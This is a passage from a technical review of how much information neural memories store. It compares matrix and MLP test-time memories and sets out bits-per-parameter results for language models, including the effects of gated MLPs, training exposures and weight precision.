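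TTT-MLP approximates this calculation by processing tokens in blocks of 16 and computing every gradient in a block from the weights at the start of that block. Loo, Tumma and colleagues (2026) point out in *ParaTTT* that each write to the output matrix within a block is then computed without accounting for the others, so the writes add up as they would under the Hebbian rule. Larger blocks run faster but follow the token-by-token updates less closely.

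Loo and colleagues propose a different approximation. They start by guessing the hidden-layer gradients at every token. With that guess fixed, the updates to both matrices become linear and can run in parallel, which gives a better guess. They usually repeat this twice. For a random MLP memory and 4,096 tokens, two rounds were as accurate as blocks of about five tokens and 32 times faster.

Even an exact calculation takes only one gradient step per pair. The memories in earlier sections were trained on the same facts for thousands of steps, so their capacities do not predict how much an MLP can store during a single reading.

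### Matrices against MLPs in language models

In the *ATLAS* ablation, MLP memories did better than a matrix memory. Behrouz and colleagues tested models with 760 million parameters and a training context of 4,000 tokens. When they replaced a two-layer MLP memory with a matrix, average perplexity rose from 19.97 to 21.03, and average accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 52.8% to 49.7%. A gated MLP did slightly better than the plain one, with a perplexity of 19.53 and an accuracy of 53.1%. The ablation table doesn't list memory sizes. At a hidden width of $d$, a plain MLP has twice as many weights as a matrix, and a gated MLP has three times as many.

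The update rule mattered about as much as the kind of memory. ATLAS normally fits a window of recent pairs at each step. Fitting only the latest pair, while keeping the MLP, raised perplexity to 21.98 and lowered accuracy to 49.3%, slightly worse than the matrix with the full window on both measures.

Tang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Modular TTT*, got the opposite result in models with 160 million parameters and a context of 2,000 tokens. A single matrix reached a validation loss of 3.038, while two matrices with a nonlinearity between them reached only 3.124, which means about 9% higher perplexity. Two matrices with no nonlinearity did about equally badly, at 3.127. The trouble therefore seems to come from updating two matrices at once, and they explain why. For a product $BA$ and the gradient $D = e k^\top$, one step changes the product by

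$$-\eta\,(BB^\top D + D A^\top A) + \eta^2 D A^\top B^\top D.$$

Multiplying $B$ by 10 and dividing $A$ by 10 leaves the stored map unchanged, but it makes the $BB^\top D$ term 100 times larger and the $DA^\top A$ term 100 times smaller. Training therefore has to find both a good starting map and a split between the two matrices that makes the next gradient step useful. Tang and colleagues compute gradients in chunks of 256 tokens, so their result may not apply to an MLP that is updated after every token.

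Their study also compares memories of equal size. Applying the SiLU function to the output of a single matrix adds no weights, and it lowered the loss slightly, to 3.021. In models with 410 million and 1.45 billion parameters and a context of 4,000 tokens, it changed average accuracy on three recall tasks by between −0.3 and +1.0 percentage points. This memory has no hidden layer, so the comparison tests only the nonlinearity, not the extra features of an MLP.

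Loo and colleagues compared matrix and MLP memories on recall tasks, where the model must produce an answer that appears in its prompt. The models in the table each have about 340 million parameters and were trained on the same 15.7 billion tokens with a context length of 4,096 tokens. ParaTTT, their MLP memory, has a hidden width equal to its input width. The memory weight counts are calculated from the layer dimensions.

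| | Gated DeltaNet (matrix) | ParaTTT (MLP) | TTT-MLP | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory weights per layer | 131,072 | 262,144 | 524,288 | Grows with text |
| WikiText perplexity | 26.57 | 25.46 | 26.12 | 25.34 |
| SWDE recall (%) | 32.5 | 41.9 | 33.1 | 54.6 |
| FDA recall (%) | 17.8 | 20.3 | 16.2 | 28.4 |
| TriviaQA recall (%) | 35.7 | 39.6 | 35.2 | 40.5 |
| DROP recall (%) | 15.3 | 14.4 | 13.9 | 14.5 |
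| Training speed (tokens per second) | 112,100 | 37,900 | 7,800 | 101,700 |

ParaTTT beat the matrix on three of the four tasks, but it had twice as many memory weights and trained at a third of the speed. TTT-MLP had four times as many memory weights as the matrix and recalled about the same amount. At 1.3 billion parameters, ParaTTT's lead on SWDE shrank from 9.4 points to 3.8 (62.8% against 59.0%). Each ParaTTT figure comes from a single training run.

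Changes that kept the MLP the same size affected recall even more. When Loo and colleagues used a simpler approximation for the hidden-layer updates, SWDE recall fell from 41.9% to 28.4%, below the single matrix's recall. Perplexity barely changed, at 25.62, so it is a poor guide to how much these memories store.

Another variant, whose output matrix starts at zero, helps to separate the effect of the nonlinear features from the effect of updating them. It scores 36.6% on SWDE. Freezing $A$ while the model read the prompt lowered the score only to 34.5%, still above Gated DeltaNet's 32.5%, even though both memories were then updating the same number of weights. But the standard ParaTTT model relies heavily on updating $A$, and its score fell to 7.4% when $A$ was frozen.

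Forgetting also limits what these memories hold. In a typical layer of the trained ParaTTT models, the stored changes are multiplied by about 0.96 at each token, which leaves less than 2% after 100 tokens. Such a layer can't hold facts from across a text of 4,096 tokens, whatever its capacity. Some layers forget much more slowly, with a factor of up to 0.998.

### A direct test of storage

To test storage more directly, Loo and colleagues trained small two-layer models to recall the values of keys that appeared earlier in a sequence. Gated DeltaNet and ParaTTT both handled 32 pairs, and neither handled 64, even in models twice as wide. ParaTTT's larger memory therefore brought no visible gain, although a test that doubles the number of pairs could miss a modest one. A single memory matrix in these models is $128 \times 128$ and can hold up to 128 pairs with exact recall, far more than either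 model managed. The test probably measures how well the models learned to write and read their memories more than how much the weights could hold.

The MLP memory did clearly better on a task that needs almost no storage. The model had to report at every position whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. In sequences of 256 tokens, ParaTTT was right 97.6% of the time and Gated DeltaNet 63.3%. Better tracking could explain part of an MLP memory's gain in language modeling, even if it stores no more pairs.

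## How much language models store per parameter, with and without gating

Language models learn facts from sentences and can store those facts in their embeddings and attention layers as well as their MLPs. Researchers measure a whole model's capacity by training it on text with known information content, such as invented biographies or random strings, and calculating from its loss how much it has learned. Some of these experiments compare models with gated MLPs to models with standard ones.

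### From loss to bits

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used a program to generate biographies of fictional people. It picks each name from 160 million possibilities and then draws a pronoun, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer at random. There are about $2.1 \times 10^{14}$ combinations of these attributes, so each person's attributes contain about 47.6 bits. The program writes the biographies from randomly chosen sentence templates, so the same facts appear in many wordings.

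With logarithms to base 2, a model's loss on a word is the number of bits about that word that the model is still missing. Allen-Zhu and Li add up the loss on names and attributes and ignore the rest of each sentence. If these totals are $L_\text{name}$ and $L_\text{attr}$ bits per person, a model trained on $N$ people has stored

$$N\left(\log_2(1.6\times 10^8) - L_\text{name}\right) + N\left(47.6 - L_\text{attr}\right) \text{ bits}.$$

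Suppose a model with 2.4 million parameters has learned about 100,000 people. Even a perfect model can't predict whose biography comes next, so $L_\text{name}$ is at least $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.61$. If the model reaches this minimum, it has learned $27.25 - 16.61 \approx 10.6$ bits per person about which names exist. If its loss on the attributes is 10 bits per person, it has learned the other 37.6 bits about them. The total is 48.2 bits per person, or about 4.8 million bits, which is about 2 bits per parameter.

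Allen-Zhu and Li prove that, apart from lower-order terms, a model's weights must contain at least this many bits on average over random sets of people. Like Nichani and colleagues' bound for the cross-entropy loss, this result covers models that have learned only some of the facts.

### Two bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures

Allen-Zhu and Li trained GPT-2-style models, which have ungated MLPs, with 1 million to 500 million parameters. The models learned facts about 10,000 to 10 million people. The best ones stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. Depth and width made little difference, except that models with one layer stored slightly less. At this rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain.

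A model had to see each fact about 1,000 times to store 2 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li call each appearance of a fact an exposure, whatever its wording. After 100 exposures per fact, a model stored only about 1 bit per parameter.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, studied what happens during these exposures. They trained a transformer with 8 layers and 44 million weights outside its embeddings on similar biographies, and tested it on wordings that were not in the training data. The model first learned how common each answer was. Its loss then stayed for some time at the lowest level possible without information about individual people, before the model began to learn who had which attributes.

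The length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. Each training step covers a fixed number of biographies, so the plateau lasts for roughly the same number of exposures per person however many people there are, and it takes up a larger share of a short training run. During the plateau, the attention layers learn to find the name in the text. When Zucchet and colleagues gave a new model the attention patterns of a trained one, the plateau disappeared. Training first on a subset of the people also left the model with more knowledge at the end. They report losses instead of bits per parameter, but their results help explain why models store so little during the first exposures.

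### When gating costs capacity

Allen-Zhu and Li also trained LLaMA and Mistral, two newer designs with gated MLPs, as well as GPT-2 models with smaller MLPs or none. The table gives approximate peak rates in bits per parameter. In the last column, the figures for gated MLPs and for no MLPs follow from the ratios Allen-Zhu and Li report.

| MLPs in the model | 1,000 exposures | 100 exposures |
|---|---|---|
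| Standard | 2 | 1 |
| Standard, a quarter of the size | 2 | 1 |
| Gated | 2 | 0.8 at worst |
| None | 2 | Below 0.7 |

After 1,000 exposures, gating made almost no difference. LLaMA models with fewer than 10 million parameters stored slightly less than GPT-2 models, but this gap closed when their input and output embeddings shared weights. After 100 exposures, GPT-2 stored up to 1.3 times as much as the gated designs, even in large models and with the best learning rates.

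To find the cause, Allen-Zhu and Li changed LLaMA back into GPT-2 one feature at a time. Replacing the gated MLPs with standard ones clearly increased how much the larger models stored per parameter, even with the same activation function. Changing the activation function had no noticeable effect, and changing the tokenizer mattered only for very small models.

They suggest that gated MLPs are less stable and take longer to train. A later paper in the same series, *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025), supports this. Allen-Zhu compared gated and standard MLPs with $8d^2$ weights each, again after 100 exposures. Adding small layers that mix the vectors of neighboring words increased the parameter count by about 0.5% and raised the capacity of the gated models by 10% to 15%, about half of what they had lost through gating. The same layers did not reduce the capacity of models with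 standard MLPs. The gated MLPs could evidently hold more than they had learned in 100 exposures.

This also fits Dugan and colleagues' finding that SwiGLU and ReLU MLPs need almost the same number of weights, because they trained the MLPs for up to 20,000 passes over the facts. Gating therefore seems to affect how quickly a model stores facts but to have little effect on how many it can eventually hold.

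Other text in the training data can affect capacity far more than gating does. When seven eighths of the training text described people who hardly ever reappeared, capacity for the facts in the remaining biographies, measured after 100 exposures to each, fell by a factor of 20. Adding a special marker to the start of each of these remaining biographies reduced the drop to a factor of 2.

The table gives rates per remaining parameter, so the models without MLPs stored fewer facts in total. In a GPT-2 layer, the MLP has $8d^2$ weights and attention has $4d^2$, so removing the MLPs removes two thirds of each layer's weights. The equal rates mean that a weight in an attention layer stores about as much as a weight in an MLP after long training. After 100 exposures, models with small MLPs did as well as those with full-size ones, while models with none did much worse, so even small MLPs seem to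 help a model learn facts quickly.

### Why gated layers became standard

Gated layers spread because they lowered the loss on ordinary text. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) trained versions of the T5 transformer to fill in missing stretches of web text. The versions differed only in their MLPs. The gated and bilinear MLPs had 2,048 hidden units and the others had 3,072, so all had the same number of weights. The table gives the loss on held-out text, computed with natural logarithms.

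| MLP | Loss after 65,536 steps | Loss after 524,288 steps |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.997 | 1.677 |
| GELU | 1.983 | 1.679 |
| Swish, no gate | 1.994 | 1.683 |
| Bilinear | 1.960 | 1.648 |
| ReLU gate | 1.953 | 1.645 |
| SwiGLU | 1.944 | 1.636 |
| GELU gate | 1.942 | 1.633 |

After the longer training, SwiGLU's perplexity was about 4% lower than that of the ReLU MLP, and the bilinear MLP's was about 3% lower. Most of the improvement therefore came from multiplying two linear terms, not from the gate's nonlinearity. Repeated short runs of the same model varied by only 0.003 to 0.010. The average score on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, rose from 72.8 with ReLU to 73.8 with the bilinear MLP and 74.6 with SwiGLU. Shazeer offered no explanation for these improvements.

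Later models adopted gating for similar reasons. *MosaicBERT* (2023) added it without narrowing the MLPs, because the larger model gave better results for any given training time. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) names PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen as model families that use SwiGLU, but notes that wide adoption doesn't prove that SwiGLU's particular shape is necessary. According to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), there is still little theoretical understanding of why gated layers succeed.

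Shazeer did not measure fact storage, and average loss on text is a poor substitute for it. Rare facts affect only a few words in ordinary text, so one model can have a lower loss than another while knowing fewer of them. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a 1.3-fold difference in capacity could mean recalling 70% of the facts instead of 90%, but that gating improves results on standard benchmarks by around 1%. However, Allen-Zhu found that gated MLPs did noticeably better on arithmetic that combines several memorized results, and slightly better at tracing many dependencies at once.

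### Random strings and higher rates

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on strings of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token contains 11 bits, so a string contains 704. To calculate how much a model had stored, they took the total number of bits in the training strings and subtracted the number needed to encode those strings using the trained model's predictions. They repeated this with training sets of different sizes and took the largest amount that each model stored.

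Their GPT-2 models had 1 to 8 layers and about 100,000 to 20 million parameters, and stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored 25.1 million bits, equal to the information in about 35,700 strings.

Each model trained for a million steps on batches of 2,048 strings, so each string in a set of 35,700 would get over 50,000 exposures. That is far more than the 1,000 exposures in the biography experiments and could explain part of the higher rate. Morris and colleagues also trained one model on much larger sets. With 8 million strings, each string got about 256 exposures, and the model stored about 45% fewer bits than it did with smaller sets.

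The number of bits stored per parameter hardly depended on where the parameters were. Based on the layer dimensions, the embedding table held about 80% of the smallest model's weights and the MLP about 10%, and the model stored 3.9 bits per parameter. In the model with 6.86 million parameters, the MLPs held about 60% of the weights, and the model stored 3.7 bits per parameter. The 3.6-bit figure is therefore an average over all of a model's weights and may not apply to its MLPs alone.

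Other experiments on random data found much lower rates. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) adapted the method of Morris and colleagues to random labels and measured 0.785 bits per parameter. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained models on 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits each, with each sequence's frequency proportional to one over its rank. They found about 0.5 bits per parameter in one-layer models and 1 bit in 12-layer models.

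The rarer sequences in this experiment got few exposures. According to Nguyen and colleagues' fit, a 12-layer model with a million parameters memorizes about the 10,000 most frequent sequences. The least frequent of these appears only about 420 times during training.

The number of exposures a model needs also depends on its earlier training. When Nguyen and colleagues switched to a new set of random sequences halfway through training, models learned the new set much faster than the first. The largest one-layer model learned some new sequences after a single exposure. It forgot the old sequences, but restoring its old MLP weights raised its accuracy on them above chance, so the MLPs must have held at least part of what the model had memorized.

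*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates the size of closed models from the facts they know, and gives a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. But a model that saw most of its facts only 100 times might store just 1 bit per parameter, half the lower end of that range.

In all these experiments, capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. Basareh and colleagues argue that earlier studies found this pattern because they trained too briefly and tuned too little. Their own runs allowed up to 40,000 exposures per fact. However, the slow growth in weights they found excludes the embedding table, so it doesn't rule out a fixed capacity per parameter when the table is included.

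### Precision

Storing weights at more than 8 bits each adds little capacity. When Morris and colleagues trained with 32 bits per weight instead of 16, the average rate rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li rounded the weights of trained models and found that the rate stayed at 2 bits per parameter with 8-bit weights but fell to 0.7 with 4-bit weights.

*Bits and Memories* (2026) found a similar drop for passages that language models can reproduce word for word. Models lost almost none of these passages with 8-bit weights, but a model with 410 million parameters lost nearly three quarters of them with 4-bit weights, and its perplexity rose by about 70%.

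Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that models might store more at 4 bits if training took the rounding into account. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) trains low-precision models this way and concludes that, for a fixed amount of memory, it is better to have more parameters than more bits per parameter. However, it bases this on loss on text, not the number of stored facts. Morris and colleagues and Allen-Zhu and Li both tested precision on GPT-2 models, whose MLPs are not gated, so it is unclear whether gated MLPs tolerate rounding equally well.

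### Comparison with a single matrix

The best full matrix stores 0.72 bits per weight in the limit of large dimension, so rates of 2 and 3.6 look about three to five times better. Part of this gap comes from the limiting formula, since the finite-size correction raises the matrix to about 1.07 bits at $d = 1{,}000$. The rest is hard to interpret because the language models differ from the matrix in several other ways:

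- **Embeddings.** The matrix has to work with fixed random keys and values. A language model trains its embeddings, which can store facts themselves.
- **Attention and depth.** Attention weights also store facts, and each layer can build on the output of earlier ones. Extra computation alone doesn't seem to help, though. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) ran the biography test on models that apply the same layers several times. According to *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026), this repetition did not raise the rate above about 2 bits.
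- **Fact distribution.** The figure of 0.72 is for one-to-one fact sets, but many people in the biographies share an answer. With random keys at $d = 768$, Cover's limit allows a matrix to store a two-way attribute such as the pronoun for only about 1,500 people, or 0.003 bits per weight. On biographies, a single matrix could therefore fall far below 0.72.

The higher rates of language models are also only weak evidence that nonlinear hidden units help. After 1,000 exposures, the GPT-2 models without MLPs stored about 2 bits per parameter too, so a transformer can reach this rate without MLP hidden units, although the attention layers in these models still contained a nonlinear softmax.
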